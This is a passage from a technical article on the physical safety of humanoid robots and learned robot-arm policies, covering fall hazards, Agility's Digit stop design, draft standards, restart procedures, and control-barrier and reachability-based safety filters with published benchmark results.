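The packing arm carries about 15 J of kinetic energy at full speed. Modelling a falling robot as a rigid rod gives only a rough estimate, because a real robot's knees and hips would bend. In this estimate, the robot's head reaches about 13 times the speed limit that the contact formula gives for the packing arm at a person's chest. The fall takes about 1.3 s from a starting lean of 5°.

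False alarms also become dangerous when cutting power makes the robot fall. The PFH excludes them because an unnecessary stop counts as a safe failure. Suppose a power cut-off trips falsely once every 1,000 hours. The packing arm loses a few minutes of output each time, but a humanoid falls. That is 10⁻³ falls per hour, 1,000 times the highest PFH allowed for PL d. A cut-off with an excellent rating could therefore make a humanoid more dangerous than it would be without one.

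Humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of no one who had been seriously injured or killed by a humanoid. This is weak evidence about the risk of falls near people, because Digit, one of the few humanoids with a long working record, has worked behind barriers.

### How Digit's stop function developed

*Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics' own account, begins in a research laboratory where safety was far from a priority. By the third generation, Digit's only safety function was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. If communication between the controller and the robot failed, Digit would fall, which created risks the company had not previously accounted for.

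Agility doesn't describe the circuit, but the usual design of a safety link would explain the falls. The controller sends a message every few milliseconds, and the machine cuts its motor power when the messages stop. This is the right behaviour for a fixed arm, because a broken cable then can't disable the emergency stop, but it makes a legged robot fall whenever the connection is lost.

The next version of Digit had an onboard safety controller that could intervene if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision. Its safety functions met PL d, according to The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025). Agility also added a category 1 stop, which also activates if the connection is lost. According to heise online, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. Staff at the customer's site received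 a pendant so they could intervene too.

A category 1 stop still needs a rule for when to cut the power. If a timer cuts it after 3 s, a robot that needs 4 s to steady itself will fall. If the safety controller instead waits to confirm that the pose is stable, a robot that never reaches a stable pose stays powered, possibly while thrashing. An engineer can combine the two rules, so that the controller cuts power once the robot is stable or when a timer long enough for the slowest normal stop runs out. A robot that is still unstable when the timer runs out will fall.

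Agility Robotics did not consider these measures enough to protect people working around Digit. Each robot it has deployed works behind physical barriers, which the company says separate the robot from employees when its motion or stability presents a risk. The barriers also protect people if the robot falls, a hazard the PL d rating doesn't cover.

### Digit 5: what Agility has announced and what it has certified

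Digit 5 is supposed to share a floor with people while keeping a safe distance, which Agility calls cooperative safety. The commercial reason, according to the company's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), is that a warehouse can't take 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

techAU reports that the robot can move around a person, stop or sit down, and that a separate safety controller triggers these responses if someone gets too close. The choice depends on the kind of human presence detected, as chief technology officer Pras Velagapudi explains in TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. If someone is at a distance, Digit 5 moves aside or waits for them to pass, and it may sit if they come very close. Sitting makes sense physically. If it lowers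 the centre of mass from 0.9 m to 0.4 m, it removes more than half of the energy a fall could release. All of this relies on AI that detects people correctly.

Agility Robotics is also adding safeguards outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes the company's partnership with FORT Robotics on a pendant that stops a robot immediately and on systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors.

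These are design goals, and Digit 5 is not yet certified. Agility expects a CE mark, early access for customers in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year. For most machinery, a CE mark rests on the manufacturer's own declaration, so buyers should also ask which safety functions an independent body has assessed, and to what level. Velagapudi says the robot's main computer is part of a safety case the company is still building. Before the launch, an Agility interviewee said in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the company had already solved cooperative safety, but that claim is about a design, and the earlier PL d rating doesn't carry over to new functions.

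There is more evidence for Digit 4. Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* reports Agility's claim that Digit 4 was the first humanoid to pass an independent assessment against the standards of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, on a customer's production line. But robots before Digit 5 had to work behind barriers, so the assessment can't show that Digit 5 is safe without them.

Agility also cites more than 65,000 operating hours. Even if nothing dangerous had happened in that time, the formula for failure-free testing would only show, with 95% confidence, a rate below

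$$\frac{3.0}{65{,}000\ \text{h}} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{-5}\ \text{per hour},$$

which is 46 times the upper limit for PL d.

### When the safe state depends on the part that failed

To sit down, a humanoid needs a working balance controller to keep its centre of mass above its feet while its hips and knees bend. Digit's balance controller is partly learned. According to NVIDIA, reinforcement learning refines the robot's whole-body controller over millions of simulated episodes.

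If a passer-by triggers the stop, the balance controller is probably working and the robot can sit. The problem arises when the balance controller caused the stop, perhaps because it reacted badly to a wet floor or because a knee encoder started to report the wrong angle. The safety controller can detect that the robot is swaying, but it has to send the command to sit through the balance controller, which is already failing.

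The reliability calculation has the same gap. If sitting is the safe state, everything the robot needs to sit is part of the safety function, including the orientation sensor, leg drives, battery and learned controller. Nobody has a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) for the learned controller, so the function can't be rated. The Unitree humanoid behind a light curtain had the same weakness.

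Conventional parts can also fail. Brandt, in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, points out that a power failure, a defect or a software error can each make a humanoid fall, and that the reliabilities of its components multiply. If each of twelve leg joints works throughout a sit-down 99.9% of the time, all twelve do so only 98.8% of the time, so about one sit-down in 84 fails. Brandt is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which sells fixed arms and has a commercial interest in pointing out the weaknesses of humanoids, but the arithmetic is sound for any robot that needs all its joints.

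### Ways to remove the dependence

One option is a simpler backup controller that does nothing except bring the robot to a crouch. Engineers can write it by hand, review it and run it on the safety controller with its own orientation sensor. Whether it can save the robot depends on how the robot is moving when it takes over. A standard estimate uses the point

$$x_c = x + v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

where $x$ is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, $v$ its speed and $h$ its height. The robot can come to rest without taking a step only if $x_c$ lies within the area its feet cover. With $h$ = 0.9 m and 10 cm of foot in front of the centre of mass, it can be moving at no more than 0.33 m/s. At a walking speed of 1 m/s, $x_c$ is 30 cm ahead, beyond the toes. The backup then has to take steps as well, which makes it much harder to review, and automatic switching has to happen while recovery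 is still possible. The backup also shares the motors and battery with the controller it replaces.

Neura Robotics, a German company, designed its 80 kg humanoid 4NE1 to collapse onto itself if it can't recover its balance. In Mint, founder David Reger compares this to a building imploding. A robot that folds downwards endangers a smaller area than one that topples at full length, and its joints can slow the descent without a computer if the drives short-circuit the motor windings. But anyone kneeling at its feet is still in danger. Reger gives the example of a knee joint that stops responding. If that knee has locked, the leg may not fold at all, so a buyer should ask for drop tests with individual joints locked.

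A robot with a wheeled base doesn't fall when its power is cut, provided the base is stable without power. A robot that balances on two wheels still falls, as a legged one does. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in the base, and co-founder Yuzhe Qin says that its robot "will not fall", but that depends on the load. If an 80 kg robot has its centre of mass 0.3 m behind the front wheels, it starts to tip when it holds more than 24 kg at 1 m in front of them. Engineers can calculate and enforce this limit, which they can't do for a learned balance controller. However, wheels can't climb stairs.

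The remaining option is to keep people away. Digit 5 can reach up to 2.2 m, so with its arms raised it could hit someone 2.2 m from its feet as it falls. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers another 2.1 m during a fall of 1.3 s. Without a barrier, people would have to stay

$$2.2 + 1.6 \times 1.3 \approx 4.3\ \text{m}$$

away at all times, measured from wherever the robot might walk. A barrier strong enough to withstand the fall can stand at 2.2 m, because nobody can walk past it. Few warehouse aisles have room for either distance.

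For work on a flat floor, a wheeled base is the best choice because its safe state doesn't depend on anything continuing to work. Legged robots have no equally good solution, and buyers can't easily compare the available designs. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* summarises the work of the IEEE Humanoid Study Group, which has called for new test methods for stability and fall behaviour. Until such tests exist, a barrier is the only one of these measures for legged robots that an assessor can check with established methods.

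### Standards for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for industrial robots that have to balance, is still a draft. According to ISO's proposal, existing standards don't cover these robots because ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial sites. IEEE (2025) also finds that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when still.

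The draft listed by ISO covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, regardless of how many legs, wheels or arms they have. It applies only to workplaces with restricted or no public access, and it excludes robots that a person steers or rides. A planned second part will cover complete installations, so the first part won't include guidance for integrators on how to lay out a shared aisle.

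Agility proposed the project, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, and helps write the standard. The company has more field experience than most, but also a commercial interest in requirements that Digit can meet. However, Carole Franklin of A3, the US automation trade association, told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that the working group, WG 12, had more than 120 experts from 17 countries. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and Franklin expects publication around May 2028.

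The draft has reached consultation within the committee. It must then pass a vote among 89 member countries, as TecnoAndroid reports, and receive final approval. DIN has already opened a project to adopt the result as a European and German standard. The content can still change, so no manufacturer can claim conformity yet.

It isn't clear whether the standard will settle the question of the balance controller. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company in the working group, says the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. Such a requirement could forbid a robot to fall on anyone without stating what evidence is enough to show that a trained network will prevent the fall.

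In North America, A3 is preparing a technical report on the same class of robots, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108, which was still unfinished when Agility launched Digit 5. The related standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08-1, won't provide the missing guidance in the meantime, since ANSI notes that its 2026 edition is technically identical to the 2020 text.

### Restarting after a stop

A reset and a start are separate actions. The reset signals to the safety controller that the cause of the stop is gone, and only a later start command may set the robot in motion. After an emergency stop, a person has to do both from a place where they can see the whole danger zone. A remote operator who sees only the robot's camera image can't check behind a stack of cartons, for example.

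The packing arm may resume automatically after a passer-by leaves if the scanner covers every place where someone could still be standing. If it doesn't, the bench needs a manual reset in this case too. Neither the LLM planner nor the fleet software should be able to issue that reset.

Who may release the robot also depends on why it stopped. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes stops caused by a fault or hazard from stops caused by withdrawn permission, where the action can be safe but is no longer authorised. A trained worker at the bench can clear a jam and press reset, but a joint that failed its self-test needs a technician. If a supervisor stopped the robot because the order was wrong, the supervisor should release it.

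After a stop, the policy may also continue an action that no longer fits the scene. Suppose the packing arm stops while carrying a 3 kg item towards a box, 100 ms into a 400 ms action chunk. A worker takes the box away, clears a jam and presses reset. If the software plays the remaining 300 ms of the chunk, the arm can travel another 45 cm based on an image from before the stop, then open its gripper where the worker's hand is now.

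Old position targets are dangerous even when no old action chunk is left to run. If a worker has pushed the arm 0.25 rad out of place, a joint controller with a stiffness of 300 N m/rad applies 75 N m as soon as the power returns, which is a force of 94 N at 0.8 m from the joint. The software has to set each joint's target to its measured position before it restores power. It should also discard the old chunk, clear any memory of past images and actions, and have the planner check what is in the gripper and which steps remain.

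Even with fresh inputs, the policy may perform badly, because its demonstrations probably started from a rest pose with an empty gripper. A slow, programmed move back to that pose gives it a familiar starting point, but if the arm can't safely put down what it is holding, someone has to remove the item first. A humanoid that has sat down has to stand up again, and it could fall at any point as it does. Whoever releases it needs to make sure nobody is in the area where it could fall, which is larger than the area it needs while sitting still.

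## Correcting unsafe commands before they reach the motors

A protective stop keeps the packing arm from hitting people but interrupts its work. Many unsafe commands need only a small correction, such as a slower approach or a path a few centimetres further from the aisle. A safety filter makes this correction in software, between the policy and the joint controller. It needs a set of safe states, a rule that keeps the robot inside that set, and a way to find the command that obeys the rule and is closest to the policy's original command.

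### A barrier in one dimension

Suppose the arm is moving straight towards a stack of cartons at distance $d$ and must stay at least $d_{\min}$ away. The margin is $h = d - d_{\min}$, and the safe set contains every state in which $h$ is zero or more. The rule lets the margin shrink only in proportion to what is left of it:

$$\dot h \ge -a\,h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes, and $a$ determines how late the filter intervenes. The stack doesn't move, so the margin shrinks at the arm's approach speed $v$, and the rule becomes a speed limit:

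$$v \le a\,(d - d_{\min})$$

With $a$ = 2 per second, $d$ = 0.5 m and $d_{\min}$ = 0.2 m, the limit is 0.6 m/s. If the policy outputs 1.0 m/s, the filter sends 0.6 m/s. The limit falls to 0.3 m/s at a distance of 0.35 m and to zero at 0.2 m. An arm moving exactly at the limit halves its remaining margin, $d - d_{\min}$, every 0.35 s and never reaches $d_{\min}$.

A function such as $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the robot has at least one command that satisfies the rule. This depends on the motors as well as the geometry. An arm that follows the limit has to decelerate at $a v$, and the packing arm can decelerate at no more than about 4.3 m/s². Its top speed is 1.5 m/s, so $a$ can't exceed about 2.9 per second. A higher value would let the arm move faster near objects, but the arm couldn't brake hard enough to obey the rule.

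In three dimensions, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -a\,h(x)$$

where $x$ is the robot's state and $u$ a velocity command. The constraint is linear in $u$, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard solvers can handle within milliseconds. A command that already obeys the rule passes unchanged. If the policy requests 1.0 m/s towards the stack and 0.4 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the first component to 0.6 m/s and leaves the second alone, so the arm begins to curve around the stack. A fixed speed clamp would slow the arm even with nothing nearby.

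### Errors, delay and an approaching person

The limit of 0.6 m/s assumes perfect measurements and an instant response. If the depth camera can be wrong by 5 cm, the stack may be only 0.45 m away. If 0.1 s passes between the image and the corrected motion, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s covers another 10 cm. Subtracting both distances from the margin halves the permitted speed.

A person walking towards the arm uses up the margin too, so their speed $v_h$ comes off the limit:

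$$v \le a\,(d - d_{\min}) - v_h$$

| Situation at 0.5 m | Calculation | Permitted speed towards the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary stack, perfect measurement | 2 × (0.50 − 0.20) | 0.6 m/s |
| Stationary stack, 5 cm error, 0.1 s delay | 2 × (0.50 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.20) | 0.3 m/s |
| Person at 1.6 m/s, perfect measurement | 2 × (0.50 − 0.20) − 1.6 | −1.0 m/s |
| Person at 1.6 m/s, 5 cm error, 0.1 s delay | 2 × (0.50 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.16 − 0.20) − 1.6 | −1.62 m/s |

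A negative limit means that the arm has to retreat. The last value exceeds the packing arm's top speed, so no safe command exists. The arm also cannot reach the −1.0 m/s in the third row in time if it is still moving forwards at 1.0 m/s, because reversing takes 0.47 s at 4.3 m/s² and the person walks 0.74 m in that time. The filter therefore has to intervene much earlier. With perfect measurement, standing still satisfies the rule only while the person is at least 1.0 m away.

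### A barrier filter on a vision-language-action model

With a camera-driven policy, software must first find and measure the obstacle. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this once, before the arm moves. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, two depth cameras supply points on its surface, and the software fits the smallest ellipsoid around those points. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and the margin $h$ is the gap between the two. A quadratic program corrects the gripper's velocity 20 times a second. Each correction takes 0.36 ms on average, a small fraction of the policy's computing time.

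The filter, AEGIS, works with an existing VLA without retraining. Hu and colleagues tested it on Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5 in 1,600 simulated tabletop runs with an obstacle, such as a milk carton or wine bottle, near the target or in the arm's path. With the filter, the share of runs without a collision rose from 18.69% to 77.85%. Task success also rose, from 50.88% to 68.13%, because the unfiltered arm often knocked obstacles onto the objects it was supposed to pick up.

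Two later papers tested AEGIS again on the same benchmark, SafeLIBERO, and got collision-avoidance rates close to the original. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measured 73.0% of runs without a collision under its own test protocol. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) measured 69.25%, using a different model to identify the obstacle. The improvement therefore seems reliable for stationary objects in simulation. The original test included no people, and the gripper could move but not rotate.

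Hu and colleagues trace the remaining collisions to the steps before the optimisation. The vision-language model may name the wrong object, the detector may mark the wrong region, or the ellipsoid may be too small. One reason it may be too small is that the software discards the farthest 20% of the measured points to remove noise, and some of those points may lie on the obstacle. The method also does not protect the arm behind the gripper.

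### Guarding the whole arm against moving hazards

An ellipsoid fitted at the start of a task is soon in the wrong place if the obstacle moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared three versions of π0.5. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the unfiltered policy collided in 76% of runs. Adding a filter that had the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it lowered this to 71%. Updating the positions at every step lowered it to 27%.

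Their filter identifies the policy's target from its attention weights, internal values that indicate which parts of the image the policy is using, and treats every other tracked object as an obstacle. This takes under a millisecond, but it makes the filter depend on the policy it is meant to correct. If the policy reaches for the wrong object, the filter can stop treating that object as an obstacle. Information from the policy would then loosen a safety limit, which is not allowed under the worst-case assumption.

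Agarwal's filter also tracks the hazard, and it protects more of the arm, with five ellipsoids covering the gripper, wrist and forearm. Across six simulated conditions, one of them with a stationary hazard, the filter reduced collisions from 65.62% to 27.27% and raised the share of runs that finished without a collision from 29.35% to 50.43%. In physical tests, a small, low-cost SO-101 arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it.

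Some collisions would remain even with better cameras. When Agarwal gave the filter the hazard's exact shape and position, 14.44% of runs with stationary hazards still ended in a collision. The count is strict, since moving the hazard by 1 mm counts as a collision. But the filter is also known to leave the elbow and upper arm unguarded, predict the motion of the links only approximately, and hold each command for a full 50 ms step. The moving hazards travelled at only 50 mm/s, while ISO 13855 assumes 2 m/s for a reaching hand.

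Wilkinson and colleagues don't ask a model to name the hazard. Their filter, VLPSA, divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones from sensor data, and calculates a barrier for all the free space at once by solving Poisson's equation:

$$\nabla^2 h = f \quad \text{with } f<0 \text{ in free space}, \qquad h = 0 \text{ on every obstacle surface}$$

The solution resembles the temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls stay at zero degrees. It is positive everywhere inside and falls smoothly towards each surface. The filter then applies the barrier rule at several hundred points on the robot's surface. When the gripper picks up an object, the filter adds points around it to give it the same protection as the arm. Processing a 1 cm grid over the whole workspace takes 262 ms, which is too slow to keep up with moving people. Using 3 cm cells overall and 1 cm cells around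 the task cuts this to 8.5 ms.

| SafeLIBERO, tested by Wilkinson and colleagues | No collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| π0.5 with VLPSA, held object unprotected | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| π0.5 with VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed fewer tasks, partly because the policy kept reaching for objects that the filter blocked it from touching. Avoiding collisions matters most when the robot works near people. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a physical arm that put a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. In one continuous trial, the arm completed the task twice and the barrier value stayed positive. The trial shows that the method runs fast enough on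 hardware, but a single trial can't establish a failure rate.

### Keeping a verified stop ready

A barrier based only on distance can fail to account for momentum. If the packing arm is 0.4 m from the cartons and moving toward them at 1.5 m/s, it is still 0.2 m outside the minimum distance, but it needs 0.26 m to brake. It will therefore breach the minimum distance by at least 6 cm, whatever the filter does next.

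Reachability analysis avoids this by calculating which states the robot can still get to. One form, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, gives each state $s$ a value:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{u} V\big(f(s,u)\big)\Big\}$$

where $\ell(s)$ is the current margin and $f(s,u)$ is the state that follows after command $u$. The value is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. For the arm above, it is −0.06 m. A state with a value of zero or more has a safe way out.

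Calculating $V$ for every state is impractical for a robot arm. Seven joint angles and seven joint speeds make 14 dimensions, and a grid with 50 values in each would have about 6 × 10²³ cells. A predictive safety filter plans only from the current state, using a short sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the policy's command and ends in a known safe state, such as a standstill. The robot carries out the first command, and the filter plans again. If the filter cannot find a new plan, the rest of the old one still leads to the safe state.

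A simpler variant leaves the path alone and checks only whether the robot could stop along it. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) applies this to diffusion policies, which generate each action chunk by refining random noise. Its filter, PACS, turns the chunk into a smooth path. Up to a thousand times a second, PACS takes the next piece of motion, adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path, and calculates all the space the robot and any nearby person could occupy until the robot stops. If the robot and the person can't come into contact while the robot is moving, the robot carries out the next piece of motion. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

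The safety argument works by induction. The robot starts at rest in a safe state, and at each step it either gets a newly verified stop or uses the previous one, so it always has a verified stop available. For tasks that require touch, PACS allows contact below an energy limit, such as 0.265 J for a hand that can move away and 0.014 J for a trapped hand.

The same check on the packing arm at 1.0 m/s, with a 0.1 s delay and a 5 cm error, would require

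$$\underbrace{1.6 \times 0.33}_{\text{person}} + \underbrace{0.10 + 0.12}_{\text{arm}} + \underbrace{0.05}_{\text{error}} = 0.80\ \text{m}$$

to the nearest part of an approaching person. This is the protective separation distance again, without the large allowance for reaching, because the calculation assumes that the sensors track the whole body.

Römer and colleagues tested a physical arm on three tasks close to people: sorting blocks while a person takes some away, taking a block from a person's hand, and feeding (with a printed face in the counted runs). The unfiltered policies violated the safety limits in every run. With PACS, no run violated them, and average task success was 80%, compared with 79% without filtering. In the sorting task, the success rate was 80% with PACS and 43% with a barrier filter.

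A robot that can only brake along its path can't go around an obstacle, so if a carton blocks the way, it waits until someone moves the carton. The guarantee also treats a stationary robot as safe, so it doesn't cover someone who walks into the arm.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex design pairs a learned policy, which drives the robot most of the time, with a backup controller simple enough for engineers to analyse fully. They know the region of states from which the backup controller can bring the robot to safety. A small program monitors the robot's state and switches to the backup controller before the robot leaves that region. Engineers then need to trust only the backup controller, the switching program and its sensors, however complicated the policy is. The controller that lowers a humanoid into a crouch, described earlier, is an example of a backup controller.

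For the packing arm, the trusted controller could brake at 4.3 m/s² and then hold the arm still. Braking from 1.0 m/s takes 12 cm. Adding 10 cm for the delay, 5 cm for measurement error and the 20 cm minimum distance means the switch has to act 47 cm from the cartons, and the arm then brakes as hard as it can. Until that point the policy has full control, whereas the barrier would already have cut the speed to 0.3 m/s at 50 cm.

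Control eventually has to return to the policy. If the scene looks the same as before the stop, the policy is likely to output the same command, and the switch will block it again.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem on a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. No sensor measures how close a bag is to spilling, so people labelled images as spilled or not spilled, and a neural network learned a margin from the labels. Reinforcement learning then approximated the reachability value $V$ using experience simulated by a learned model of the robot's surroundings.

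Yes-or-no labels tend to produce a margin that jumps from safe to failed, which gives a barrier filter almost no warning. Nakamura and colleagues penalised steep changes in the margin during training to make it smoother. They also trained the value function on the task policy's actions, since the filter has to evaluate actions like these.

Two filters used the learned value. A switching filter handed control to a learned safety policy whenever the requested action scored too low. A barrier filter, LatentCBF, chose the acceptable action closest to the one requested. Each method was tested in 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions.

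| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter replaced every spill with a stall, while the barrier more than doubled the rate of safe success. The unfiltered policy performed poorly by design, because its training data included unsafe demonstrations. The switching filter isn't a true Simplex system, since its fallback is itself a trained network. Neither filter has a formal guarantee, and 60 trials without a spill are consistent with a spill rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence.

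### Unseen obstacles, wrong models and conflicting constraints

A filter can't correct for an obstacle missing from its data. The object may be hidden, or the software may have removed it. VLPSA clears its map around any object the arm has to pick up or place something in, because otherwise the arm could never touch it. A person's hand reaching for the same object could fall inside the cleared box and disappear from the map. In 6 of 624 runs of one test, Agarwal's filter guarded the wrong object because the vision-language model had supplied a plausible but incorrect name. These errors didn't show up in the average collision rate.

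The model of the robot can also be wrong. If the filter uses the stopping time of an empty arm, it will brake too late when the gripper holds a 3 kg item. Most of these filters also assume that the joint controller follows the corrected velocity closely. Wilkinson and colleagues observed that contact can make this assumption false, so one unexpected touch may lead to another.

Two constraints may be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the constraint for a passer-by requires the packing arm to retreat at 1.0 m/s while a worker stands 0.4 m behind it. The barrier for the worker permits only 2 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.4 m/s in that direction. No velocity satisfies both constraints, so the solver returns no answer.

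Designers must choose what the robot does next, and the published filters differ. PACS carries out its last verified stop, and the filter by Park and colleagues commands an emergency stop. Agarwal's implementation executes the policy's original command and records the event. That may be acceptable in a study with bottles, but near people it removes the protection when the situation is most dangerous. At the packing bench, the filter should request a protective stop from the safety controller.

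A filter that checks a whole action chunk before execution can also act too late, because someone may enter the workspace while the robot is executing the chunk. The filter should use the latest measurements to check each command immediately before the robot executes it.

### When the filter leads the policy into unfamiliar situations

Even a correct filter can make the policy perform worse. When the barrier pushes the arm sideways or upwards, the cameras show views that weren't in the demonstrations. The policy may then hesitate, miss the object, or steer back towards the obstacle. Hu and colleagues saw robots avoid the obstacle and then fail the task for this reason. In Römer and colleagues' sorting task, the barrier filter often pushed the arm away from the demonstrated paths and the policy couldn't recover. PACS avoids most of this by changing only the speed. Its policies receive images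 and joint angles but no explicit speed measurements, so their inputs still resemble the demonstrations when the robot slows or stops.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) respond in *Intervention-Robust VLA* by changing the training data instead of the filter. They argue that the policy needs training data from the places where a filter may send the robot. Demonstrators can provide this data by completing the task along different routes, such as a curve or a path offset to the left or right, even with no obstacle present. In a variant, they take several routes around real obstacles.

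The idea was tested on a physical arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct route. Each policy had 200 demonstrations, 150 of which differed between methods, and each result comes from 20 runs per task. The filter followed the AEGIS design.

| Training data and filter | Safe success, π0.5 | Safe success, GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | 0% | 0% |
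| Ordinary demonstrations, filter | 5% | 40% |
| Varied routes without obstacles, filter | 65–75% | 70–75% |
| Several ways round an obstacle, filter | 75–90% | 75–90% |

In the second row, π0.5 completed 30% of the sponge tasks and 45% of the drawer tasks without the filter, but with a collision every time. The filter prevented all the collisions, but also kept π0.5 from completing almost any of the tasks.

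Varying the demonstrations helped more than increasing their number. With the total fixed, success rose as the demonstrations showed more ways around the obstacle. Some of the benefit carried over to another task. Combining 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer raised safe success on the drawer task from 5% to 65%.

Even after training on varied routes, the π0.5 policy still needed the filter to avoid collisions reliably. Without the filter, it avoided collisions in 80% of familiar sponge scenes and 50% of unfamiliar ones. With the filter, every run was free of collisions. The obstacles stood still, so these results don't show how the policy would perform when the filter corrects its commands to avoid a moving person.

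The two approaches complement each other at the packing bench. When someone walks past, the robot can slow down along its path, because the person will soon move on. A carton left in the way requires a detour, which the policy can follow only if its training included similar routes.

### What the proofs assume

These papers guarantee that the robot stays in the safe set if certain conditions hold. Those conditions differ more between papers than the headline claims suggest.

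| Filter | What the proof covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | The gripper never touches the one named obstacle | Correct object; both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent; safe start; a stationary obstacle; exact execution of commands |
| Agarwal's filter | The modelled gripper, wrist and forearm stay clear of the hazard | Stationary hazard; exact shapes and positions; safe start; continuous correction; a safe command always exists |
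| VLPSA | The whole arm and the held object stay clear of all mapped obstacles | The map never understates an obstacle; the object doesn't slip beyond its assumed bounds; the arm follows the commanded velocity; a safe command always exists |
| PACS | A moving robot makes no contact, or only contact below the energy limit | Known upper bounds on people's speed and acceleration, measurement error, sensor delay and the robot's tracking error; safe start |
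| LatentCBF | No formal guarantee | – |

Agarwal states that the working system departs from the conditions assumed in its proof, and treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result. Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical safety margin because they simplify the condition that would prove separation.

A proof doesn't show how often its assumptions hold. A log of positive barrier values is also weak evidence of safety, because $h$ describes the gap between two estimated ellipsoids and can be positive while the real gripper pushes over a real bottle. In the example runs that Hu and colleagues plotted, $h$ stayed positive throughout, yet more than a fifth of all runs in the benchmark ended in a collision.

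A safety proof isn't enough for certification, because it doesn't cover hardware failures or coding errors. The experimental results also fall far short of what certification requires. VLPSA had collisions in 8.8% of its simulated runs. At that rate, a robot handling 100 items an hour would have about nine collisions an hour, while PL d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. The comparison is harsh, because the benchmark places obstacles where collisions are likely and most of those collisions would hurt nobody, but these factors can't explain a gap this large.

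PACS comes closest to what an assessor could accept, because its check contains no trained model and relies on the kinds of quantities the standards already use, such as walking speed and stopping time. A certified version would still need certified tracking of people, measured bounds on every error, and a safety controller fast enough to run the check. Until such a product exists, the packing bench should keep its scanner, certified speed limits and full separation distance even when a filter is added.

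## Detecting that a learned policy is failing

A safety filter acts only when a command would take the packing arm too close to something, so it misses failures that break no distance rule, such as hovering over an empty carton, closing the gripper on air or dropping the tape into the wrong box. A failure detector is meant to catch these. During each run (one attempt at a task), it calculates a score that should rise when the policy is failing, and it raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

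The score can be computed from the motion commands, the disagreement between successive predictions, how unfamiliar the camera image is, or the policy's activations (the internal numbers its network computes to produce an action).

### Reversals, jerk and speed

Motion commands are the easiest signal to use because every policy outputs them. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) tested how well these commands reveal failure in 450 simulated episodes with three policy architectures. VQ-BeT chooses motions from a learned set of discrete codes, and Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a smooth motion. Each made 200 attempts to push a T-shaped block into a target position. ACT, which outputs action chunks, made 50 attempts to pass a cube between two arms with 14 joints in total. Gupta limited position and speed in these episodes, and also ran each policy the same number of times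 without the limits for comparison.

Gupta's software records the commands and calculates several metrics for each run. The reversal rate is the share of steps, across all joints, at which the commanded motion changes direction. Jerk measures how abruptly acceleration changes. A velocity violation is a command that exceeds a speed limit.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well such a figure separates failed runs from successful ones. If someone picks one failed and one successful run at random, AUROC is the probability that the failed run has the higher score $s$, with ties counting half:

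$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{fail}} > s_{\text{success}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{fail}} = s_{\text{success}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is a coin toss. Below 0.5, the successful runs tend to score higher.

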